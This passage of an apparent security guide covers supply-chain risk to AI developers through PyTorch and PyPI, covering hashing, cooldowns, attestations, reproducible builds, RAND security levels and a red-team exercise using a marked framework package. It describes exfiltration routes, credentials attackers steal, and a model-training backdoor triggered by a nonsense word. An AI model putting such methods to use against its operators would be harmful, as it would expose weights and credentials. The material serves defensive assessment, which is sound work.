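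The terms would also make such a check difficult. Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. These limits matter for supply-chain security because staff often know about undocumented risks. At LiteLLM, a casual conversation in early October might have revealed that an experimental tool held an owner's token.

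Employee-level access, which Anthropic pledged, would be a better starting point, since an ordinary engineer can usually see which packages a project installs. But an assessor with broad access may still spend the whole visit studying the model. If a client relies on such a programme, its assessor should ask for the programme's written scope and check whether it covers frameworks, package indexes and build systems.

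Attackers can get in through outside assessors. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the security risks of letting evaluators examine a model into seven categories, including stolen credentials and access that continues after the work has finished. A client should know who will close each assessor's account and when. None of the seven categories concerns tampering with the software beneath the model.

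New commitments to outside audits may not fill the gap either. OpenAI says its programme supports the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its "safety controls". That phrase could include the security of outside software, but an auditor could reasonably take it to mean only the model's behaviour. DORA is more explicit, requiring a financial firm to identify the outsourced systems behind the functions it tests. An AI developer that hires an auditor under the accord could write a similar requirement into the contract and have the auditor list the frameworks, package indexes and outside build tools behind each model.

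## Checking the software directly

An assessor doesn't need permission to examine the files that PyTorch has published. The checks below are listed roughly in order of cost, starting with the cheapest, and a client should have the first three working before it pays for the rest.

| Check | What a pass proves | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions with hashes | The file is the one somebody recorded earlier | A file that was already malicious |
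| Internal mirror | Machines that use it get only approved packages | A bad package that somebody approved |
| Waiting period | Nobody had the release withdrawn during the wait | An attack that stays hidden for longer |
| Provenance attestation | A named build system produced the file | A hijacked build system, or malicious source |
| Independent rebuild with identical results | The file matches the source | Malicious source, or a bad compiler behind both builds |
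| Source review | Reviewers found nothing harmful in what they read | A flaw that looks like a mistake, or code added after the source stage |
| Comparison of numerical outputs | Two builds give the same answers in the tests | Behaviour that the tests don't trigger |

### Fixed versions and hashes

A client that pins a dependency to an exact version can also record the hash, or checksum, of each file. pip's strict mode requires a hash for every package, including indirect dependencies, and rejects any file that doesn't match. But a team that recorded the hash of LiteLLM 1.82.8 during the March attack would have pinned the malware.

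Pinning a version number without a hash gives less protection than many engineers expect. A release on PyPI is a collection of files, and until July 2026 anyone with a project's publishing credential could add a file to a years-old release. Pip picks the file that best suits the machine, so a company that had pinned a long-trusted version could have received a file uploaded that morning. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced the restriction that closed this gap. PyPI knows of no attack that used it, and the only explanation it can offer is that attackers hadn't noticed the gap.

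PyPI's staff had discussed the change since January 2024, but some projects relied on late uploads to support new versions of Python. PyPI checked 15,000 popular packages and found that only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. In the public discussion, *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a participant supported the rule because not everybody uses hashes and lock files.

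Those users gain the most, but PyPI warns against relying on the rule yet because users have no formal way to confirm that a release is closed. A release also stays open for its first 14 days, and the rule doesn't apply to other indexes, such as PyTorch's own. Checking hashes works in all these cases.

Pinning takes little work beyond updating the list, and it should cover build tools as well. PyPI attributes the March attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx to both projects' use of a "mutable reference" to the Trivy scanner. Their build jobs fetched Trivy by a label, which whoever controlled Trivy's repository could attach to different code. A job that fetches a tool by the hash of its source gets the same code every time.

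### An internal mirror

An internal mirror is a server where the client keeps copies of the packages it has approved. It gives the client one place to enforce hashes and waiting periods, and one log of what each machine downloaded. It also keeps working when PyPI quarantines a project, as PyPI did with PyTorch Lightning. The mirror needs little storage, since a year of PyTorch releases for one type of Linux machine takes up about 3.5 GB. It takes more staff time, because someone has to approve updates and deal with engineers who want a package immediately.

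A mirror that automatically copies every new release from PyPI offers little protection, because it passes malware on almost immediately. Engineers can also bypass a mirror. Paterson points out in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that one `pip install litellm`, typed outside a project's configuration, would have been enough to get somebody hacked. The assessor should test whether use of the mirror is enforced by trying to download a package directly from PyPI on a training machine.

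### A waiting period

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set number of days. Pip has supported this with a one-line setting since version 26.1. In November 2025, the security engineer William Woodruff made an influential argument, quoted by Willison (2025), that waiting stops most high-visibility attacks and usually costs nothing to set up. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week.

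The table includes two attacks on JavaScript packages, Axios and Nx, with times from Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns*.

| Attack | Approximate time until discovery or withdrawal | Would three days have been enough? | Would seven days have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework, November 2026 | Under 1 hour | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes | Yes |
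| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Axios, March 2026 | 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 hours | Yes | Yes |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | 5 days | No | Yes |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | 5 weeks | No | No |

Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, holds new releases back for three days by default. SecurityWeek quotes GitHub as saying that this covers the period when most attacks happen without delaying updates longer than necessary. The torchtriton case is a reason to prefer seven days, although the wait would have protected a team only if it applied to PyPI. People who install nightly builds want the newest code and might be tempted to turn the wait off altogether, when they would have needed to exempt only PyTorch's own index.

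Even 30 days would have been too short for XZ Utils, because Freund announced the backdoor 34 days after the first release that contained it. A rule in pip's settings wouldn't have applied to XZ anyway, because XZ comes with the operating system.

The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays security fixes. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* warns that attacks now come within hours of a fix, and sometimes before it, because AI makes it easier to work out from a fix how to exploit the original flaw. Dependabot therefore exempts security updates from the wait. A client can do the same, but it should base the exemption on an entry in a vulnerability database and not on the project's release notes, since an attacker who controls a release can also write its notes. A team can often wait a week to fix a flaw in loading model files if it opens only its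 own models in the meantime, but it can't wait that long to fix a flaw in an internet-facing gateway server.

Paterson objects that waiting works only because other people install the release first and get hacked. If everyone waited seven days, the first victims might be hacked on the eighth day instead. Paterson would rather have the package index hold every new release for a few days, as Debian holds packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" edition. Scanners could examine the release during that time, and the index could alert the real maintainers, who would notice a release they hadn't made. This would protect people who never change their settings, and it would make a stolen publishing credential much less useful.

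In carlana's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, a forum thread about the essay, Woodruff replied that people who wait depend on security companies paid to find malware quickly, not on victims. The agent-framework case supports this, since three such companies caught the releases. Woodruff also cites LiteLLM, but FutureSearch discovered the March malware because it crashed an engineer's machine. If everyone waited, scanners would still find a lot of malware, but probably not all of it.

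Datadog Security Labs expects patient attackers to write malware that stays inactive until the wait is over. Such malware might fool a user who watches what a package does, but a scanner that reads the code could still find it.

### SLSA levels and attestations

Pinning and waiting don't show how a project made a package. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a published scale for that. Its build levels are cumulative:

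| Level | Requirement | How an attacker could still tamper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | At any point |
| 1 | A record of how the project built the package | By forging the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | By interfering with the build from another job, or stealing the signing key during it |
| 3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | By changing the source or build instructions, or breaking into the build service itself |

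In 2023, an outsider could submit a continuous-integration job to PyTorch that left a program running on a machine used by later jobs. A build with this weakness would fail SLSA Build Level 3.

PyPI's Trusted Publishing provides much of what such records need. A project's maintainers register with PyPI the repository and build file that may publish its packages. When that build runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived signed statement of its identity. PyPI compares the statement with the project's registration and, if they match, issues an upload token that expires within minutes.

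An attestation ties the same identity to an individual file. PyPI accepts two types, publish attestations and SLSA provenance. A publish attestation proves that a particular Trusted Publisher uploaded the file. SLSA provenance identifies the repository, the exact version of the source and the process that built the package, according to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. The signature covers the file's hash, so changing a single byte of the file invalidates the signature.

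Attestations take very little work once a project uses Trusted Publishing. PyPI's *Producing attestations* explains that the official GitHub publishing tool creates them automatically. PyPI (2024) announced the system with more than 20,000 attestations already on the index. Attestations succeeded the older PGP signatures, and Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped build the system, lists the index's ability to verify them as an advantage in *Attestations* (2024). ONNX, a project that maintains a file format for exchanging models, attests its releases and publishes the command for checking them.

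The person checking has to decide beforehand which repository and build file to expect. An exact comparison with the expected repository would have caught the lookalike in LiteLLM's October records, but checking only that the signature was valid would not have.

A missing attestation can be a warning if a project normally provides one. In December 2024, attackers inserted code into a build job at Ultralytics, which makes an image-recognition library, and stole its PyPI token. According to slides from FOSDEM, an open-source conference, the attackers' second release had no build provenance. A client that required provenance would have rejected that release.

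### What PyTorch provides

PyTorch uploaded version 2.15.0 without Trusted Publishing, and PyPI lists no provenance for any of that version's files. Customers therefore can't confirm that the official package meets even Level 1. Some of PyTorch's internal rules do resemble Level 3 requirements, such as building releases on machines that exist for only one job.

Debian's *wheel_to_pypi.sh*, an archived copy of a release script from PyTorch 2.6, helps explain the gap. The script downloads finished packages from PyTorch's own server, repackages those whose version number includes a hardware label, and uploads them to PyPI. Repackaging changes a file's hash, so an attestation made during the build would no longer match. PyTorch also can't simply attach a signature to a manual upload because, as PyPI's *attestation internals* explains, the signer has to match the Trusted Publisher that uploaded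 the package.

PyTorch has good reason to keep a person between its build system and PyPI, since two researchers easily took over its build machines in 2023. But customers get no evidence of what happens at that step. An assessor can check part of it by unpacking a file from PyPI and comparing it with the corresponding file on PyTorch's server. The contents should be the same, apart from the version label and the records that depend on it. A difference might mean that somebody uploaded an altered package with a stolen PyPI credential. A match would be no evidence about whether the build system was compromised, because that system produced both files.

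### Rebuilding PyTorch

An independent rebuild can fill much of this gap. If an outsider compiles the same source and gets a file identical to the published one, nobody altered the published file during or after its build, unless they interfered with both builds in the same way. PyPI can't perform this check itself. It stores the files people send and has no way to verify that they came from the claimed source, as the security researcher David Wheeler noted in a mailing-list post (Wheeler 2023, in *Introducing*).

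Compiling PyTorch is practical, since its instructions estimate 30 to 60 minutes for a first build and at least 10 GB of disk space. Producing a file identical to the published one is much harder, because the result depends on the exact compiler, libraries and settings. *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* points out that Python packages don't record which source they came from. Compiled packages can now include a list of the tools that built them, but the build software doesn't fill it in automatically. The article proposes that trusted companies rebuild packages and report matches to PyPI, which could display the results.

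Linux distributions have shown that PyTorch's source can produce identical builds. In 2021 the Guix distribution found that its builds of PyTorch varied. Courtès (2021), in *python-pytorch is not reproducible*, reported that a bundled library called NNPACK caused the variation, and that PyTorch itself built identically once Guix had separated the two. In March 2025 Reproducible Builds, a project that compiles Debian's packages twice and compares them, got identical results for Debian's PyTorch 2.6.0. But Debian compiles its own edition from modified source, so this result is not evidence about the package on PyPI.

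Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard* describes a commercial attempt to rebuild PyTorch with the same features as the official packages. At first the rebuilt version crashed before any tests ran, partly because the build had picked up a mathematics library that happened to be on the machine. Another component made the packages 4 GB larger until Chainguard copied PyTorch's own way of including it. The work doesn't verify the official files, because Chainguard used its own compiler tools and aimed to match PyTorch's behaviour rather than produce identical bytes.

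Outsiders can't rebuild some of the software because NVIDIA publishes many of its libraries only in compiled form. A client can compile a working PyTorch from source, but no public rebuild is currently known to match an official package.

A client that used its own build instead of the official one would not need to trust PyTorch's build machines and upload process. But it would have to repeat the work for each release, about every eight weeks, and its own build system would become a more attractive target.

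### Reading the source

Even if a rebuild matches the released software exactly, the source code could still contain an attack. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need about 11,000 hours, or six years of full-time work, to read the 2.2 million lines of PyTorch 2.6.0 once. The project would release about 39 new versions in that time.

Professional audits therefore cover selected parts. In January and February 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits examined ExecuTorch, the part of the PyTorch project that runs models on phones and other small devices. The auditors concentrated on how it loads model files and handles memory. Woeste reports 42 findings with security impact in *PyTorch ExecuTorch Audit Complete!*, eight of them rated high. The auditors recommended a complete review because, within their limited scope, they had mainly found failures to check incoming data. When a client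 cites an audit like this, the assessor should find out which parts it covered and whether the client runs the corrected version.

Most clients will get more from reading what has changed between versions. For a small text-processing library, that may be a few dozen lines. In PyTorch, reviewers can start with changes to the build scripts and the code that loads models. They should also compare the published source archive with the repository, since part of the XZ backdoor existed only in the archive.

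### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a deeper limit in a 1984 lecture called *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers often compile a new version of it with the previous one. Thompson showed how an attacker could exploit this:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret password whenever it compiles it.
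2. The attacker adds a second change, so that the compiler also recognises its own source and inserts both changes again.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source, installs the result and restores the clean source.

From then on, anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. Recompiling both programs doesn't help, because the installed compiler puts the changes back each time. An independent rebuild of PyTorch that used the same bad compiler could match the official package exactly, with a backdoor in both.

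Wheeler developed a partial answer called diverse double-compiling, which he set out in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation. Suppose the assessor has a suspect compiler, *A*, and the source that supposedly produced it, *S*. The assessor first confirms that compiling *S* with *A* gives *A* again, then needs a second, unrelated compiler, *T*:

1. Compile *S* with *T* to get a new compiler, *B*. Its bytes differ from those of *A*, because *T* translates code differently, but it should do what *S* specifies.
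2. Compile *S* with *B* to get *C*.
3. Compare *C* with *A*.

If *A* is clean, *A* and *B* are two translations of the same program and should produce identical output from the same input, so *C* will match *A* exactly. If *A* contains Thompson's trick, *B* won't reproduce it, and *C* will differ from *A*. *T* can be flawed or even harmful, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used open-source compiler that built the PyTorch package Chainguard inspected.

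A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read that source for malicious code. The method also requires the source, and NVIDIA doesn't publish it for the compiler tool that generates the final instructions for its chips. Few clients need to run this check themselves, because for most of them a stolen publishing credential is a far more likely danger than a self-copying compiler backdoor.

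### Comparing numerical outputs

In the last check, the assessor tests what a package calculates, regardless of how it was made, by running the same tests on two builds and comparing the results. The comparison has to allow for small rounding differences between compilers.

Chainguard did something close to this when it ran PyTorch's own test suite on both its packages and the official ones. One full run took over 30 hours on a single graphics chip. Testing every combination of four Python versions, three versions of NVIDIA's software and two sets of packages would have taken 24 runs, or 720 hours, and cost $22,564 on machines with eight chips each. With older chips, most of the tests would cost about $532, and those that need several chips would add about $350. Chainguard reduced the cost further by not testing every combination. The tests revealed at least three differences that the company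 might otherwise have missed.

A short training run could also expose the altered loss calculation that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied. In the earlier illustration, the hidden loss raised the total from 0.50 to 1.60, far more than any rounding error. If the malicious code alters a random tenth of the batches, a comparison of 50 batches has about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of including at least one altered batch. The comparison would miss code that activates only when training is nearly finished. It would also miss a backdoor that needs a trigger, unless the tests happened to include that trigger.

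Two builds of the same source share any flaw in that source, so comparing them would not reveal a planted one. To look for such a flaw, the assessor can compare PyTorch's results with those of an older version or another framework. An unrelated framework is unlikely to contain the same sabotage, but its results differ more for legitimate reasons, and those differences take longer to explain.

### What RAND asks for

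RAND's 2024 study sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, roughly matched to attacker categories OC1 to OC5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Supply-chain measures it adds |
|---|---|
| SL4 | Strict lists of the programs that may run, especially in isolated environments; SLSA Level 3 for all software used |
| SL5 | Strong limits on software and hardware providers, for example only internal development or an extremely reliable source |

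RAND adds the SLSA requirement only at SL4, so a company at SL3 can use the official PyTorch package without it. The experts RAND consulted disagreed mostly about details at SL3, but more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Nobody outside the PyTorch project can show that the official package meets Level 3, which is a practical problem for a company that claims SL4. Buying a rebuilt version may not solve it, since Chainguard describes its Python packages as Level 2. The company could build PyTorch itself on a Level 3 system, but it would still depend on NVIDIA for evidence about the compiled libraries. The client's list of permitted programs also has to include individual Python packages, because if it contains only the Python interpreter, any malicious package can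 run inside an approved program.

SL5 is harder to reconcile with public open-source development. Version 2.14 of PyTorch had 487 contributors, and RAND gives no test for what makes a source "extremely reliable". A company could keep a private copy of PyTorch and review every change before accepting it, but that would amount to maintaining its own framework. RAND considered SL5 as a whole unattainable in 2024 and expected that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

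## Running an exercise that starts from a compromised framework

A red team can't publish a malicious version of PyTorch, but it can start with the access that such a release would give an attacker. In an assumed-compromise exercise, the client grants the testers this access. The exercise shows the client how far an attacker would get inside the company and how long its staff would take to notice, but not whether PyTorch would have stopped the release.

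Much of the damage in a supply-chain attack happens after installation. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates carried a backdoor. The operation began in 2019 and is usually attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 organisations installed the backdoor, and the attackers chose just over 200 of them for further attack. The malware stayed dormant for about two weeks before contacting its controllers, and the attackers had access for around 14 months before anyone caught them. A customer had little chance of spotting the bad update before installing it, but better internal defences could have limited what the attackers reached and shortened the time they had access.

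### What to give the testers

Nevo suggests giving the testers three kinds of privilege to stand in for a state's resources. They might start with credentials that a capable attacker could probably obtain. They might also get a description of the security system, which saves them months of working it out. Finally, they might get a fixed number of free passes, three in Nevo's example. When the team reaches a defence it can't beat, it uses a pass and carries on as if it had a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about.

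Nevo's advice to tie part of the testers' fee to their success and to keep the test secret from the client's security staff applies here too.

European banking tests give testers less help at the start. The European Commission allows "leg-ups", information or access that the client provides when the testers are stuck and have no reasonable alternative. Withholding help until then shows how far the team can get unaided, but the team can spend weeks getting in. To test for a compromised framework, it makes more sense to have the compromised package in place on the first day and keep leg-ups for later obstacles.

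RAND builds some of the same ideas into its security levels:

| Level | Testing that RAND adds |
|---|---|
| SL2 | An accredited outside organisation reviews the system and runs a penetration test before the company considers it secure. The company also runs a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Continuous penetration testing, including of buildings. An elite, well-funded outside red team gets the system's design, its source code, employee credentials and other access that would let it test more of the system |
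| SL4 | The red team has a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. People and automated software both try to get data out, starting from inside the protected environment that holds the weights |
| SL5 | A dedicated team searches for unknown vulnerabilities that could affect the system |

Under RAND's requirements, testers first receive access at SL3, through employee credentials meant to test insider threats. At SL4, automated software keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside address, as a malicious package might. But RAND doesn't specifically ask for a test with a tampered framework at any level, so a company could meet the SL3 or SL4 testing requirements without running one.

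RAND also requires independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed. Testers examine each one separately, and RAND counts the failure of any layer as a failure of the whole system. The client can use the number of layers to decide how many free passes to give the testers. A company with four independent layers should still be able to stop a team that has used three passes. At a company with two layers, a team with three passes could get through both without testing either, so one pass is enough.

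RAND offered these levels as a guide, not a formal standard, but others are now developing standards from them. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, listed talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and on a set of SL5 requirements in its agenda for a workshop on AI data centres. A client that says it meets SL3 should state which version.

### Published exercises

The closest precedent is a test at a large financial technology company, described in Praetorian's *Red Team Supply Chain Attacks in Modern Software Development Environments*. The testers spent a week preparing a backdoored Java component and the tools to control it. One of the company's engineers put the component in the internal store that supplied dependencies to the company's builds, and the testers waited for an ordinary build to pick it up. They then used their access to the build system to reach deployment secrets and cloud resources,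 and eventually took full control of a production application with "little to no detection". Two of the company's staff knew about the test and answered questions so that the testers didn't waste time on irrelevant systems.

Praetorian also describes a client with well-defended laptops. Phishing achieved little, and when the client deliberately ran the testers' malware on a laptop, the laptop's detection software stopped the attack from going further. The client then ran malware in its production and build environment. The testers gained privileged access to several production databases and found that the build machines lacked the detection software installed on the laptops. An exercise that ended with the phishing would have missed these weaknesses.

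Phylum's *Encrypted npm Packages Found Targeting Major Financial Institution* reports that, during an exercise in November 2023, a bank's red team took over a developer's computer and altered a common library in the bank's internal store so that it fetched another package from the public index npm. Several development groups installed the altered library. Phylum, a security company that scanned public indexes, noticed the npm package, decrypted it, worked out which bank it targeted and warned the bank of an apparently sophisticated attack.

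The red team had encrypted its code so that it would run only on the bank's machines, which protected other users. But the public package still caused a false alarm and let outsiders study the bank's test. A client can avoid both problems by keeping the test package on its own servers.

Computer Weekly's *How one red team exercise averted a new SolarWinds-style attack* describes how Palo Alto Networks' red team broke into a customer's development environment. The company concluded that a competent attacker could mount a similar supply-chain attack within days. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Anatomy of a Cloud Supply Pipeline Attack*, the testers found 26 Amazon cloud access key IDs written directly into files.

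All these accounts come from security vendors, which have little reason to publicise an exercise that found nothing. The accounts show that the method is practical, but not how often clients fail. They also concern ordinary business software, and no comparable exercise on an AI developer's training machines seems to have been published.

### Preparing the package and the paperwork

Suppose an AI company wants to know what would happen if a tampered copy of PyTorch reached its machines. The testers take the PyTorch package the company already uses and add a marker, a small piece of code that runs whenever a program loads PyTorch. The marker sends the machine's name and the time to a server inside the company, without altering any calculations.

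A few employees form a control team, which knows about the test and can stop it. One of them approves the marked package, adds its hash to the company's list of approved hashes and puts it in the internal mirror. The team lets the package through because the exercise assumes that the company's preventive checks have already failed. The testers can test those checks separately beforehand by offering an unapproved copy and seeing whether the machines refuse it.

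Before any of this, somebody with authority over the affected systems signs a document that names the testers, the machines, the dates and the people who can halt the test. If the company rents its training cluster, the owner may also have to agree. The document should set at least these limits:

- The marker runs only on listed machines and stops working on a fixed date.
- It may record a secret's name and location, but never its value.
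- If the marker can't reach the collecting server, it does nothing, so that it can't interrupt a training job. The testers try it on a short job first.
- The control team blocks the marked package from anything the company releases. Otherwise a company that builds products from the same mirror could send the package to its own customers.

The same document should include the removal plan. At the end of the test, the control team restores the original package, clears stored copies of the marked package and rebuilds every machine image that contains it. The testers shut down the collecting server and securely delete the data they gathered. The European Commission also expects testers to plan for backups, since a company that restores an old backup months later could reinstall the marked package. Searching for the package's hash a month after the test would catch copies the cleanup missed.

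### What to measure

The number of machines that load the package matters more than the number that download it, because the marker runs only when a program loads PyTorch. The control team compares the marker's reports with the company's inventory. In a real attack, the company would have overlooked any machine that reports but isn't in the inventory.

On each machine, the marker checks which secrets it could have opened. The list of secrets to check can be based on what real malware steals. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* describes a 2026 attack that collected SSH keys, signing keys, logins for stores of container images, and the settings files in which programs often keep passwords. A later version also listed everything the infected machine could reach in Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The client should also list what each machine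 can reach in the cloud, because one cloud identity may give access to hundreds of files that are not on the machine.

To test outbound traffic, the testers send made-up data by several routes. These should include more than an unfamiliar server, which is the easiest destination to block. The fake torchtriton package used DNS queries, and the bank's red team used the bank's own Microsoft Teams system. Red Canary's *Supply chain compromises* describes a self-copying npm attack in 2025 that sent stolen keys to public pages on GitHub, which most software companies allow their machines to contact. The testers can imitate this with a private GitHub account that the client controls.

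The testers should also try sending out both small and large files. RAND gives the example of a protected server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years to copy, but a three-kilobyte key would take less than half a minute. Such a limit could protect the weights on that server and still let out a key to another copy of the weights.

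Time to detection runs from when a machine first loads the package until a person recognises that something is wrong, so an unread alert doesn't count. At SL3, RAND recommends frequently comparing security-critical software with a protected reference copy, or gold image. This should expose the marked package, unless the company made a new gold image from the mirror after the package arrived. RAND also suggests planting a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm if anyone opens it, though many of its experts doubted that such traps work.

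A company can't rely on public warnings to limit the damage. In March 2026, npm removed the malicious Axios releases within three hours, but Google still helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries. Attackers may start testing stolen keys within hours, as happened to LiteLLM's customers, so detecting a bad package the next day would often be too late to protect them.

Once the security staff notice the package, the control team stops them from alarming customers or the police but otherwise lets them respond as usual. If nobody notices by an agreed date, the control team tells them. The last measurement starts when the staff notice or are told, and ends only when every exposed credential has stopped working. Issuing new credentials is not enough, as LiteLLM and Aqua both discovered. The testers never copied the secrets, so someone at the client has to try the old credentials.

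The invented results below describe a four-week exercise for which the company had set aside 44 machines in its training cluster.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Machines that loaded the package | 212, made up of 131 laptops, 37 build machines and 44 training machines. The inventory had omitted 22 of the build machines |
| Credentials within reach | 96, including one for the store of model weights |
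| Small files sent out | Blocked everywhere to an unfamiliar server; blocked only from laptops by DNS; allowed everywhere to GitHub |
| A dummy file as large as the weights | Stopped by a limit on outgoing data |
| Time to detection | 31 hours |
| Time to replace all credentials | 4 days by the company's first count, but 6 days in fact, because two old credentials still worked |

An attacker could have used at least one stolen credential for a little over seven days, including the 31 hours before detection. The company would gain more from replacing credentials faster than from detecting the attack faster. If it had cut detection time to three hours and changed nothing else, the attacker would still have had about six days.

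The European rules require the testers and defenders to go through the attack together within ten weeks after the test. This is often when the client finds out why an alert went unread. The client must then write a plan that gives the cause of each problem, the people responsible for fixing it and a completion date.

### If the defenders catch every package

If the security staff detect one package, that is weak evidence that they would detect the next. Even if the company repeats the exercise with 20 different marked packages and the staff catch all of them within the time limit, the true miss rate could still be above zero.

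If the true miss rate is *p*, and each package is an independent test, the chance of catching all 20 is (1 − *p*)²⁰. With a miss rate of 14%, this is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score therefore rules out only miss rates above about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. At a 14% miss rate, an attacker who tried five different packages would have about a 53% chance of getting at least one past the defenders.

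| Packages tested, all caught | Highest miss rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the defenders had missed one of the 20, the upper limit would be about 22%.

The 14% figure is too optimistic if the packages resemble one another. If a single rule caught all 20 because they all contacted the same server, the company has in effect tested that rule once. It could test four methods of sending data out, with five packages for each, but then the limit for any one method is 45%. In either case, the result applies only to packages like those tested, so it is not evidence about a package that never sends anything out.

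Few companies will seed 299 packages to get the limit down to 1%. Seeding a few varied packages is usually a better use of the money, because the client can fix each weakness this reveals without knowing the exact miss rate.

### The client's likely objection

A client that does badly may object that a real attacker would never have had the access the testers started with. Nevo anticipates this objection. The testers received that access only because the client and the assessor thought a more capable attacker could get it, so the client can't later dismiss the result on those grounds.

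This reply works only if somebody wrote down the reasons beforehand. For each privilege, the plan should list which attacker could obtain it and the evidence for that. The marked package is easy to justify, because small groups have repeatedly got malicious code into packages that AI companies install. Three zero-days are harder to justify for a client that mainly fears lone criminals. Such a client could fairly object to findings that depended on the granted privileges, but it should object before the test starts.

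The exercise shows what would happen after a bad package arrived, and the client is right that it doesn't measure how likely that is. A company that checks hashes and waits a week before installing new releases should face this situation less often, so it can argue that the finding is less urgent, but not that the 96 credentials were safe.

### How such exercises mislead

Some markers are too easy to spot. Defenders may catch a package because its name contains "test", or because it uses a well-known testing tool that antivirus software recognises. The testers should keep the package's ordinary name and copy the behaviour of a real attack. Some of the markers should also wait two weeks before doing anything, as the SolarWinds malware did. In the review afterwards, the defenders should explain what gave each package away, and detections that relied on a clue no real attacker would leave should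 not count.

Defenders may also have heard about the test beforehand. The person who runs the mirror might mention the strange package to a colleague, or the finance department might ask the security team about the contractor's invoice. The control team should record everyone who knew about the test and when they found out. If the person who raised the alarm already knew, the time to detection is not a valid measure of how quickly defenders would notice a real attack.

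Clients often want to leave out the training cluster because they don't want to interrupt an expensive run. Results from laptops are a poor substitute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that training machines exchange so much data that dividing up the network and inspecting its traffic become less useful. It also warns that an attacker who compromises the systems that manage the machines could spread across the cluster. A client can reserve a few machines between runs, as in the example, provided they have the same software and network rules as the rest. If the client refuses, the assessor should say at the start of the report that the test left out the machines that handle the weights.

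The marker also leaves the model unchanged, so the exercise can't show whether anyone would notice a package that altered training. Checking this needs a separate test on a small model that the company will delete afterwards. For example, the control team could approve a package that teaches the model to answer a nonsense word with a fixed phrase, then see whether the usual checks of the code, the training records or the finished model reveal the change. Sinha and colleagues recommend that security red teams add randomised tests, varied conditions and methods for finding rare failures when they examine AI systems, and the company's model testers could do the same here. Finding the phrase would be encouraging, but a real attacker would choose a different trigger and might hide it better.

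### A specimen finding

The assessor could report the example exercise like this:

> A tampered copy of PyTorch could give an attacker working credentials for about a week. The red team ran a marked copy from the internal mirror for four weeks. It loaded on 212 machines, 44 of them in the training cluster, and could have read 96 credentials, including one for the store of model weights. Small files left the training machines by DNS and through GitHub, but a limit on outgoing data stopped a dummy file as large as the weights. Security staff recognised the problem after 31 hours, and the last exposed credential stopped working six days later. The control team approved the package, so the exercise assumed that the company's preventive checks had already failed. The plan justified this assumption by citing the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM, which put malicious code into a genuine package. The red team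 used no free passes. The exercise did not examine PyTorch's own review and release process, the rest of the training cluster or the systems that manage it. The marker changed no calculations, so the exercise did not test whether staff would notice sabotage of a model. It used only one package, so the company can't estimate how often it would miss others.
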